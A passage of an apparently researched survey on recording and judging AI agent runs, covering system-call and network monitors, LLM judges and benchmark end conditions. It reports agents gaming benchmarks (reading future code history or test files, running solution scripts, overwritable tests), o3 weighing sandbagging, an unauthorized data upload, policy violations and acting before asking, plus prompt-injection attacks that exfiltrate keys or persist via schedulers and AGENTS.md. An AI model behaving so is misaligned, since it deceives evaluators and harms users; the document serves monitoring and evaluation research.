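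The judge can only infer that a file was lost, relying on the Linux renaming rule and assuming that nothing else intervened. In the argument's notation, the judge is filling in s_t and T from outside the log. The inference is reasonable for the moment of renaming, but it is a poor basis for saying that the scan is gone, since a backup program might have kept a copy or a colleague might have restored it a minute later. The log and the verdict on the script would be the same in each case.

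### Judging with and without the steps

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much a judge gains from seeing the steps of a run. In the test, an agent handles refund requests at a simulated customer-support desk. A written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund the exact amount or escalate the case, and then reply. Like a real payment system, the software will issue a refund even if the agent skipped the eligibility check.

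A fixed script produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi's program also made 300 faulty ones, each by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it, so that every returned result was genuine. There were six types of fault, with 50 runs each. Four types left the reply to the customer exactly as it was:

- looking up the order again instead of reading the refund policy
- requesting the policy for an invented product
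- issuing a refund without the eligibility check
- refunding an unauthorized amount.

In the other two, the agent stopped early or added an invented promise to its reply.

The same 14-billion-parameter language model judged all 400 runs twice, first using only the customer's request and the final reply, and then using every step, with instructions to check each one against the procedure.

| Runs | Flagged from request and reply | Flagged with steps, told to check each |
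|---|---|---|
| 200 faulty, reply unchanged | 34% to 76%, depending on the fault | 100% |
| 50 faulty, stopped early | 100% | 96% |
| 50 faulty, invented promise | 50% | 18% |
| 100 correct | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge's rates of 34% to 76% reflect the type of case, not detection of the faults. When a fault leaves the reply unchanged, this judge receives the same input as for the correct run, and it gave both runs the same verdict in all 151 such pairs where it judged both. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, for example. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the matching correct runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones. On these four types, the difference is zero for the reply-only judge and 100 percentage points for the judge with the steps. By the same-records lemma, a better model would not have helped the reply-only judge.

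The two judges had different instructions as well as different records, so Mohammadi later varied these separately. When the model saw every step but was asked only whether the reply was right, it still achieved a difference of 69 points on the faults that left the reply unchanged. It caught all 100 refunds issued without the check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. The model needed the steps to detect these faults, and the instruction to check them accounted for the rest of the original difference between the judges.

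A judge can reach the wrong verdict even when the record is sufficient. In one case of an invented promise, the reply claimed that the agent had canceled a subscription that no result had mentioned. The judge found all six steps correct and reported no fault, with a stated confidence of 0.92. A smaller model given the same records and instructions flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one.

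These numbers come from one simulated desk, where each faulty run had a single planted fault. The steps also included a line of the agent's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing actions and results. When Mohammadi had a language model act as the agent in 60 runs, the advantage of seeing the steps was no longer clear. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of them, and the step-checking judge flagged 6. However, the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 4. An early stop usually changes the reply, so a judge can catch it from the reply alone. Seeing the steps matters most when an agent breaks a rule and still sends a normal-looking answer.

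The later tests used the same model and prompt, at temperature zero, with a newer version of the program that runs the model. The reply-only judge's flag rate on the four unchanged-reply faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. A reader with a log that records only the model's name would not know the program had changed and could not explain the drop.

### Scores that mislead

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, usually reduce each run to pass or fail. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs, compared their findings with reports from testing organizations, and sorted the ways these scores mislead into three groups. A score can misstate what the agent can do, be accurate but fail to predict how useful the agent is in practice, or hide conduct that would make the agent unsafe to deploy.

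SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix bugs in real code. Some agents used the version history to look at a future state of the code. This inflated their scores, because the benchmark is supposed to predict performance on new bugs, and the history of a new bug doesn't contain the answer yet. An action-result log is enough to reveal this behavior, because reading the history takes a tool call and the result contains the later code.

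Scores can also be too low. On CORE-Bench, a grading rule with overly strict ranges for numerical answers underestimated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. The agent's actions alone would not reveal this error. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that the log also include the grader's input, criteria and decision. In another evaluation, the benchmark's prompt contained an instruction to abstain in some cases, while the harness's prompt encouraged the agent to return as much as possible. A judge needs the complete context to diagnose that conflict.

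A passing solution may still be of little practical use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which the projects' maintainers would not have accepted about half of the passing SWE-bench solutions. The reasons included poor code quality and failure to follow the project's standards. The log can contain the code, but someone who knows those standards still has to read it.

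Web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy violated that policy in nearly 40% of their successful tasks. A check of the final result would count all these runs as successes, but a judge with the policy and the full tool calls can find many of the violations. A log of actions and results is less conclusive about motives. OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately underperforming on a test, then answered honestly. Its answer showed no sign that it had considered this, and the evaluators found out only because they had its reasoning text.

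## When to add fuller machine recording

An action-result log has one entry per request, however many other actions the request triggers. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) describes, running a command is the most common tool call for both Claude and Codex. One command can start a script that starts other programs, which can open hundreds of files or contact websites. The log keeps only the command and whatever the script printed.

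*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with an agent that checks bibliographies. Someone has tampered with its instructions so that it runs a script called sync_cache.sh before it reports. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server, then runs the normal check of the references. The log contains one command that finished without an error, while an operating-system recording shows a program opening a private key and then connecting to the server.

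If the agent had printed the script before running it, the log would contain the script's text, and a careful reader could find the upload there. But agents can run scripts they haven't read. The invoice agent wrote its own renaming script, so the log includes it. If the firm had supplied the script instead, the log would contain only a command and "12 renamed", and the best remaining clue to the lost scan would be the repeated name in the email.

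Bühler and colleagues also looked for unexpected activity in successful runs. They ran Codex with three models on 77 tasks, three times each, and kept the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers then read summaries of the commands, files and network hosts. In 16 of the 88, at least one run included activity they judged unrelated to the task, such as contacting an irrelevant service or reading the benchmark's own test files. In two, the agent ran the benchmark's solution script instead of working out the answer. However, the study compared machine recording only with the tests. A good action-result log would also show a command that prints a test file, so 16 in 88 doesn't estimate how much such logs miss.

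### What each kind of recording adds

A program has to make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start another program, open a file or use the network. Recording these requests, known as system calls, produces a list of process and file events. An entry typically gives the program, the file or address it used, the result and the time. System call recording is usually the only kind that shows which files a program read. A script that copies a private key leaves the key unchanged, so comparing the files before and after the run wouldn't show that the script had read it.

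Recorders differ in which events they keep. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) records renamings, the event that matters for the invoices. AgentSpy's summary of a run lists programs started, files opened and hosts contacted, so it would omit the renaming, although its detailed log should include it. But Agent-Warden records only operations that succeeded, so if the system refused an agent's attempt to open a forbidden file, Agent-Warden would not record the attempt.

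Network recording adds a record of which outside machines the agent's programs contacted and when. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but it uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site without authorization, only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. A network record would show contact with that site even if a script had done the uploading. Most traffic is encrypted, so the record would usually not contain the uploaded text.

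Snapshots are copies of the environment from before and after the run, and the difference between them is the net change. Storing only a fingerprint of each file takes less space. For the invoices, fingerprints would show that 11 of the 12 original contents survive under new names and one is gone, but only a full copy could restore it. Snapshots record changes made by any program, but not which program made them. They also miss any file created and deleted between the two copies.

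Screen video is useful when an agent works through a graphical interface. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that a record of a click on some region of a web page means little until someone maps it to an event, such as a click on the "approve" button. Video shows what was on the screen, which is needed for that mapping. It can also mislead a judge, because many agents receive only still screenshots, and a warning that appeared between two of them would be in the video but not in the agent's context. Even a complete video covers only one session, so, as Ezell and colleagues note, browser images may not reveal whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier one.

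### Linking model messages to machine events

The model's messages and the machine's events normally end up in separate records. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, join them without changing the harness. Their system uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel when a chosen event occurs. It works in four steps:

1. It copies the messages between the harness and the model while they are readable, just before encryption on the way out and just after decryption on the way in.
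2. It records system events from the agent's process and every process descended from it.
3. It links messages to events using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event follows a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the two share text such as a file name or web address.
4. A second language model reads the joined record and returns an analysis with a confidence score.

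AgentSight copies the messages that the harness exchanges with the provider. If the provider returns the model's reasoning as a separately encrypted block, as OpenAI does for Codex, AgentSight would presumably get the same unreadable block.

Zheng and colleagues report three case studies. In the first, an agent had to download and build a program. The program's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden command, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, from which the second model identified an attack. In the second, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments. An ordinary action-result log would have been enough to find this, since it would contain the repeated calls and identical errors. In the third, six coding agents working on one project sometimes held each other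 up by locking files, which would be much harder to find in six separate logs. All three cases are successes, and Zheng and colleagues give no rate of missed attacks or false alarms.

The clues fail when an effect comes late. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who gets an agent to write a script and add it to the computer's hourly schedule. An hour later, the scheduler runs the script, which gives the attacker control of the machine. The scheduler doesn't descend from the agent, and an hour is far longer than 500 milliseconds, so AgentSight has no basis for linking the attack to the agent.

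AgentLoupe attaches the link to the files themselves. It gives each new prompt sent to the model an identifier and labels the process that sent it. The label passes to any process that this one starts, any file it writes, and any process that later opens or executes that file. Network connections can also carry labels. In a test of the scheduled attack, AgentLoupe traced the outgoing connection back through the scheduler and the script to the original request. In a second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session followed the instruction, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

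If every process that reads a labeled file passes the label on, much of the machine's activity may soon appear to be the agent's work. AgentLoupe limits this spread by giving each independent prompt a new identifier and linking it to the old one where there was an influence. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones. They infer from AgentSight's design that it would fail on these attacks, and they leave a side-by-side test to future work.

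Agent-Warden also passes labels through files, but it doesn't read the model's messages. In its test, an agent's script wrote a file, another program renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed this chain in all 30 runs on each set-up, while an application-level log recorded only the steps inside the agent's own software. The researchers planned the chain in advance, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how well it works on a busy machine. Agent-Warden also links every finished process to its parent, even if the parent never used the process's output.

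### The agent's account beside its intercepted calls

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) instead have the agent fill in an "agent execution record" as it works. For each step, it writes down why it is acting, what it concludes from the result and how that changes its plan. In their example, an agent investigating a database failure writes that it will check a service on all nodes "to identify failing node". These records make thousands of runs easy to search and compare, but the reasons are still the agent's own statements.

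Three interceptors therefore record what the agent did. One sits between the agent and its tool servers and copies each request and response. Another logs each shell command before it runs. A third watches the working folders for files that appear, change or disappear. The agent can read these logs but can't alter them.

After the run, a separate program compares the two sides and calculates a fidelity score from 0 to 1. It looks for calls the agent left out or invented, and for tool names or inputs that don't match. In Vispute and Kadam's example, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn.

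The invoice agent could get a perfect score here even though the scan was gone, because it did run the script and send the email, and its account of those calls would match the interceptors' logs. The interceptors also capture less than a recording of system calls would. The shell interceptor logs the command that starts a Python program but not the files the program reads, and the folder watcher doesn't record reads. Vispute and Kadam describe a planned evaluation of the method but have no results for the score yet.

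### Effects without a purpose

For the invoice run, the useful part of an event record would be the two lines that rename different scans to the same name. From those lines, a reviewer could tell that one scan overwrote the other and wouldn't have to interpret the script.

The event record would contain the same two lines if the firm had told the agent to keep only the corrected version of invoice 1047. It includes neither the firm's request nor the text of the invoices, so a judge with only this record couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake or followed an instruction. The judge also needs to see what the model had read when it made the choice.

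Bühler and colleagues ran into this problem. In one run of the bibliography task, the recording showed contact with the search engines Bing and DuckDuckGo, and the two assessors counted the DuckDuckGo search as unrelated activity because the task hadn't specified it. The agent's log makes the search look more reasonable, because it shows that the agent tried a web search as a fallback after a publication database returned only approximate matches. The assessors consulted the log whenever they found the agent's intent unclear, but even with the log, the label depends on how strictly one reads the task.

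Fixed rules have the same difficulty. In a security test, the agent carried out a hidden malicious instruction in 18 of 25 runs. AgentSpy's rules flagged 14 of those 18 and raised no alerts in 25 runs without the instruction. In the four runs they missed, a script added an outside address to a code project's settings, so that a later upload could send the code to an attacker. The agent was permitted to make this change in its own workspace, and the same change would be normal in many projects.

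The volume of events is a further problem. Starting Python opens many library files before the first line of a script runs, so the two important lines would sit among a lot of routine ones. AgentSpy deals with this by counting how often a run uses each command, file and host. It turns the counts into shares and compares two runs by dividing the sum of the smaller shares by the sum of the larger ones:

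similarity = Σ min(p_a, p_b) / Σ max(p_a, p_b)

Here p_a and p_b are the shares of one resource, such as a host, in runs a and b. AgentSpy calculates this separately for commands, files and hosts and averages the three. Sets of runs from one task were more similar than sets mixed with another task in 92.2% of comparisons. The measure is useful for finding a run that differs from the others, but it discards a lot of information. If one run contacts the same hosts as another in the same proportions but twice as often, their host similarity is still 1. Two invoice runs could also look nearly identical even if only one of them lost a file.

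### Which question needs which record

More recording is worth having only if it answers a question that a simpler record doesn't. The table gives the minimum record that is normally enough to answer each question.

| Question | Least sufficient record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did it request a forbidden recipient? | Tool calls with full arguments | Mail that a script sent without using the email tool |
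| What did the script do to the files? | File events, including renamings | The purpose, and usually the contents |
| Was any other file changed? | Fingerprints of every file before and after | Who changed it, and changes that somebody later undid |
| Did the agent or another program change it? | File events linked to the agent's processes | Delayed changes, unless labels follow the files |
| Did it read a private file? | File events that include reading | What it did with the contents |
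| Did its programs contact an outside server? | Network traffic | What they sent, if the traffic was encrypted |
| What was on the screen when it clicked? | The screenshot at that step, or screen video | Whether the model noticed it |
| Did the message arrive? | The recipient's mailbox or mail server | Whether anyone read it |
| Can the firm recover the lost scan? | A full copy from before the run | Why the agent overwrote it |

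As with the March emails, showing that an agent didn't do something takes more records than showing that it did. Showing that it never emailed a forbidden address requires a record of every way it could have sent mail, including through scripts and websites.

No amount of recording on the agent's machine can answer the question about arrival. The email tool may return "sent" when a mail server accepts the message, and the network record may show a connection to that server, but the accountant's mail system could still reject it. The evidence has to come from the other end. (Outside records of this kind are also useful for testing whether a log is true.)

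The invoice firm would need only a full copy of the folder from before the run and a count of the files afterwards to detect the loss and repair it. Recording process and file events becomes worthwhile when the agent runs programs whose text isn't in the log, when the machine holds secrets that a program could read, or when the firm wants to claim that nothing else happened. The firm has to decide before the run, because it can't record these events later.

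### What recording costs

The published tests of running time are fairly reassuring.

| Recorder | Measured by | Test | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | Three coding tasks, 3 runs each | 0.4% to 4.9%, mean 2.9% |
| AgentSight | Bao and colleagues | Three coding tasks, 5 runs each | 1.7% to 4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | Bao and colleagues | The same three tasks, 5 runs each | 4.5% to 8.0% |
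| Agent-Warden | Cui and colleagues | Artificial load of process and file operations, 90 rounds | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| AgentSpy | Bühler and colleagues | 12 comparisons, 10 runs with and 10 without | No significant difference |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Agents' run times vary so much that the median was lower with recording on in 8 of the 12 comparisons, and recording can't have made the agents faster. In another comparison, the median rose from 107 to 141 seconds, but the increase was not statistically significant. Ten runs are enough to detect only a large slowdown. Bühler and colleagues calculate that confirming the differences they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition.

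The delay from logging tool calls is unlikely to bother anyone unless the agent makes thousands of quick calls. Nian and colleagues measured 8.3 milliseconds for checking and recording a call, which is small compared with the 16.8 seconds that the average call takes in *TraceLab*. A few very long calls dominate that average, though, and 70% of Claude's calls finish in under a second.

The storage needed depends heavily on what the operator keeps. Vispute and Kadam estimate about 560 kilobytes for a ten-step run if the harness saves the whole accumulated state at every step, compared with 25 to 130 kilobytes for their own format. They call this a preliminary comparison based on a stylized run. Neither estimate includes disk copies or screen video, which can be far larger, or the time people spend reading the records.

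### How long to keep the records

Investigators often don't know which records they need until something has gone wrong. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and deployers keep complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and for other components such as filters. They should also keep timestamps, version histories, errors, the actions the agent attempted and how it got access to each tool, for example through the user's login. An incident report can contain a redacted version of these records, and investigators can ask for the full one.

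Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period that the operator extends if an investigation begins. For riskier work, such as handling money or making purchases, they suggest longer retention from the start. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default, which may make a thorough investigation impossible.

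The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk systems. Pustozerova and colleagues read Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) together as requiring automatic logging throughout a system's lifetime and retention of the logs for at least six months. These provisions don't prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation between agents, so a log could be kept for the required period and still omit an email's recipient. Six months may also be too short if an attacker compromises a system gradually and nobody notices until later.

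The duties have not started. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers. An agent that renames invoices would probably fall under neither annex.

Privacy law is a reason to record less, since the EU's data protection rules require organizations to limit the personal data they collect. Redaction only partly solves this, because if a firm deletes the recipients from a log, a judge knows no more about them than if the firm had never recorded them. Storing the records can also create new risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information in its report.

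Another objection is that keeping everything turns into surveillance. A recording of an agent in a shared inbox contains other people's messages, and screen video from an employee's computer may capture the employee's work along with the agent's. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research by Chappidi and colleagues which found that record-keeping for accountability can change how an organization works, raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance. People who expect their employer to read the records may move sensitive work elsewhere, making the records less complete.

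Shi and DiFranzo add that accountability requires a way to question a decision and get it corrected, as well as a log. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found clear evidence of monitoring records in 37, ways to recover from a wrong action in 2, and a way for people to challenge an action in 1. The sample was not representative, and companies may have procedures that they don't publish. Still, the counts suggest that designers describe recording much more often than what an affected person can do with the record. That person may need to know only what the agent did that affected them, under what authority, and which organization is responsible, and to have a way to get the action corrected. An organization can provide this without giving every manager the full recording.

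Operators can also reduce what they capture. AgentSpy runs the agent in its own virtual machine and logs system calls only from the agent's account and processes. On a shared computer, that restriction would keep colleagues' activity out of the log, but it would miss the scheduled attack that Bao et al. describe, because the system's scheduler runs the script. If the agent has a virtual machine to itself, the operator can record every process without recording colleagues. This would work well for an agent handling 12 scanned invoices, which the firm can copy into the machine, but not for one that has to work in a shared inbox.

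## Writing the end conditions of an ordinary task

Full records of the invoice run would show that a scan went missing from the folder. They wouldn't show whether the run counts as a success, because the firm never wrote down what success was. It asked for renamed files and an email with the new names. Most people would assume that all 12 invoices must still be there afterward, but a checking program would test for that only if somebody had included it.

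End conditions are the written statement of what must hold for a run to count as successfully finished, including what must not have changed. Their author has six things to do before the run:

1. Fix the starting state and record it.
2. State the goal as facts about the environment that someone can check.
3. Admit every outcome that the user would accept.
4. State the rules that hold during the run, such as getting approval before a payment.
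5. List what must not change.
6. Say when somebody reads the state.

The agent's own statement that it has finished is not one of the conditions, whatever stopped the run.

The starting state matters because the check compares the end of the run with it. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, the harness resets the applications, takes a snapshot, runs the agent, takes a second snapshot and grades the difference. If the starting state changes over time, a task can break without anyone noticing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers. Some of OSWorld's browser tasks relied on live websites. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section broke, and one agent's measured performance there was 28 percentage points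 too low.

Stating the goal as facts that must be true at the end rules out work that only looks finished. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 40 tasks that use a real calendar, mailbox and notes application. In one run, the agent wrote a good briefing on competitors but saved its appointments as a calendar file and its notes as a text file. The content was right, but nothing appeared in the user's calendar. In a version where agents only described their changes in text, one model's average score rose from 59.78 to 66.71 and another's from 59.74 to 64.57, although each model ran each task only once.

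The environment can make such a goal impossible to check. MedAgentBench simulates a hospital's patient records. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), when the agent tries to change a record, the harness reports success without changing it, and the grader then scores the agent's message.

### Goal, process and protection

Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *BizAgentBench*, turn end conditions into a formula. Their 50 tasks follow procedures at a large payments company, and a language model plays the customer. They write the history of a run as τ = (s₀, e₁, s₁, …, e_T, s_T), where each s is a state of the business records and each e is a tool execution or an outside event, such as a refund arriving. Task i succeeds when

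Success_i(τ) = G_i(τ) ∧ P_i(τ) ∧ F_i(τ)

The sign ∧ means "and", so all three parts must hold. G covers the requested outcomes, P covers the rules for how the agent reaches them, and F covers the protected objects and forbidden side effects.

Each part needs its own records. Checking G usually requires the final state, though a goal such as "paid by Friday" also requires a timestamped receipt. Checking F requires the state of the protected objects before and after the run, plus a record of anything that left the environment, such as an email. Checking P requires the history.

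In one task, the customer's account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. The agent has to pay an accountant $60 and then $40. It makes the first payment at once, which empties the account. A refund of $18.66 and an adjustment of $50 then come in, the agent pays the $40, and the account closes at $28.66. The payments and the closing balance are correct, but the agent broke the $20 rule. A run that waited for the money before paying could keep the rule and close with the same balance, so by the same-records lemma no judge can decide P from the closing balance alone.

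A harder case is a run in which the agent tried to make a payment before the customer had approved it. The payment tool rejected the attempt, the customer then approved, and the payment went through. No money moved without permission, but Zhao and colleagues count the attempt as a breach of P. A firm could reasonably decide not to count it, which would change the scores. Qwen3.8-27B reached the goal but broke a process or protection rule in 14 of its 150 runs, and 8 of those involved a rejected attempt. If those 8 runs broke no other rule, ignoring rejected attempts would raise the model's success rate from 32.7% to 38%.

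| Model | Goal | Process | Protection | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (50 runs) | 64.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol (150 runs) | 64.7% | 94.7% | 100.0% | 61.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (50 runs) | 38.0% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (150 runs) | 42.0% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 32.7% |

The difference between the goal column and the last column is the share of runs that a check of goals alone would wrongly pass. It ranges from 0 for Claude Opus 5 to 9.3 points for Qwen3.8-27B. High process and protection scores mean little by themselves, because an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules.

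There are two ways to write F. *CFAgentBench* lists forbidden changes separately from expected ones, but such a list covers only the damage that its author foresaw. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead lists the changes the user has authorized and counts every other change as a violation:

CD(τ) = set(W(τ)) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

W(τ) is the sequence of changes the agent successfully made, and A_explicit contains those the user authorized. A_implicit is a short list of bookkeeping changes that the author also allows. CD, for "collateral damage", is whatever remains of W(τ) after removing the changes in both lists. W(τ) excludes refused calls, so the early payment attempt would not count as collateral damage. The second method is safer for most office tasks, but its author has to list the acceptable bookkeeping changes or the check will reject harmless runs.

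The benchmark contains 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 11 models each attempted every task once. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% also made an unauthorized change. That figure includes runs on 45 deliberately vague tasks, which have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as having met the goal. On the 156 clear tasks, the figure is 4.1%.

### Matching a state, running tests, applying criteria

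A task's author can check a goal by comparing the final state with a prepared one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business cases, such as returning an item or changing an insurance policy. The agent may take any route, but the database must match the target at the end, so a duplicate record or a change to an unrelated object fails the run. Other checks cover requirements that can't be checked from the database. Exact matching gives the same result every time and catches damage that nobody thought to list. It works well when only one final state is right, as when a customer moves a booking to a named flight, but if several are right, it rejects all except the prepared one.

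STAGE-Claw's definition avoids this by using a set of acceptable final states, S_G. A run succeeds if its final state, s_H, is in S_G. It is difficult to describe the set without listing every member.

For code, tests can serve as the end conditions. Each task in SWE-bench comes from a real bug report and has two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other passes before the fix and should still pass afterwards, so it works as a protection condition. Tests can accept a fix that their author didn't anticipate, and they are easy to rerun. But they can't detect problems in behavior they don't exercise.

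Some requests have so many good answers that neither method fits. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 77 tasks of this kind, such as finding a bag under $75 for full-day backpacking. Each task has criteria set before the run, 7.6 on average, but no fixed answer. In a task about renting a studio, the agent may recommend any one to three properties. Its cost calculations must be correct and within the limits, and each rent and availability date must appear on the property's listing page.

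Huang and colleagues check the criteria in three ways. A program tests arithmetic and file structure. A second check compares the agent's claims with the pages it cited. A language model then scores each part of the work from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5. A run passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3.

This method accepts good answers that nobody predicted, but it lets strengths make up for faults. The results of the first two checks go to the language model as information and can't fail a run by themselves. Huang and colleagues chose this rule because one unreachable web page may hardly matter to a report. It would be a bad rule for the invoice task, where the agent has failed if only 11 of the 12 files survive, however well it wrote the email. An author can combine the methods. *CFAgentBench* uses state comparison as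 the main check for about 90% of its tasks and a language model only to score the quality of written replies.

### Vague, impossible and slow tasks

A user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. The end conditions can require the agent to ask which one the user means, or they can accept either email. *Task Success Is Not Enough* requires the agent to ask, so any change it makes before asking is a violation. The models were told to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they acted first in 38.8% of runs on such tasks. The rate ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2.

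This check covers only changes, so an agent that did nothing and asked nothing would pass. The condition should also require the agent to ask the question. It seems right to insist on this when the agent can't undo the action, as with a sent email, and to accept any sensible reading of the request when the user can easily undo it.

If agents can ask questions during a test, someone has to answer them. In BizAgentBench, a simulated customer reveals facts only when they become relevant. When Zhao and colleagues put all the customer's facts into the opening request, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate rose from 43.3% to 70.0%. A task author who removes all vagueness is therefore testing a rather different ability.

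Similarly, an agent can pass an impossible task by doing nothing. τ-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. These make up 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. The agent passes them if it leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent returning empty replies therefore passes them all. That agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

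An agent that checked the ticket and refused the change leaves the same final state as one that did nothing. The end conditions should therefore require what *From Evidence to Action* (2026) calls "investigated non-action." For the ticket, the database must be unchanged, the action-result log must show that the agent looked up the booking and the fare rule, and the reply to the customer must include the reason the change isn't possible.

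Some actions take effect slowly, so it matters when the result is checked. A refund may settle days after the agent requests it, and a mail server may hold a message for an hour. Each deadline therefore needs a timestamp from the environment, since a later check alone can't show when something happened. In EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues judged one fixed set of agent outputs three times against the live web. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, because prices and availability had changed. They consider this sensitivity to time useful, since an outdated recommendation helps the user less. But the drop isn't evidence that the agent decided badly, so someone judging its decisions should check at once or save copies of the pages.

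Requiring an agent to wait can also make a task impossible. In another BizAgentBench task, the agent must book priority delivery by minute 0, but the warehouse doesn't confirm its stock until minute 1. If an author added the sensible-looking rule "confirm the stock before booking", no agent could meet the first delivery deadline.

### How conditions go wrong

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks based on two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the check is positive if and only if the agent has solved the task. They applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. They also found weaknesses in how all ten reported results.

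The checklist has three items for checks that compare states. The accepted states should include every state a successful agent could produce. The check should cover what ought to stay the same as well as what ought to change. The target state should be complex enough that an agent can't match it by changing nothing or making a trivial change. τ-bench's impossible tasks fail the third item.

An agent may also be able to change the check itself. SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without knowing the password. An agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. End conditions and the programs that check them therefore belong where the agent can't change them.

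Even careful authors get conditions wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that survived a review in which three experts looked at each candidate. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 of them, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

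- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the problem never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One problem describes a single fault in a function, but its tests also cover two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These are shares of the 138 audited problems, not of the whole benchmark. They amount to about 82 problems, or 16% of its 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the audit was likely to find tests that reject correct work and unlikely to find tests that accept bad work.

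OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of all 731), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number could be higher.

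*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole set and estimates that 15% to 24% of its tasks are unsolvable. This range is closer to OpenAI's estimates than it looks, because OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. Without the tasks that have this as their main fault, OpenAI's two figures would fall to about 23% and 25%.

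EverydayBench also deliberately tests for needs that the user never stated, but unlike the requirements in the wide tests, a competent person could have inferred them. Anyone planning to buy a short-term rental near Asheville, North Carolina, would want to know whether the area allows them, so an agent asked about the market there loses points if it doesn't check. OpenAI draws the same line when it criticizes prompts for omitting requirements that are "not reasonably inferable". Nobody could guess the name get_annotation from a bug report, for example. For the invoices, an agent can easily infer that it shouldn't lose any, but not that it should mark duplicates in a particular way.

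### Trying the conditions out first

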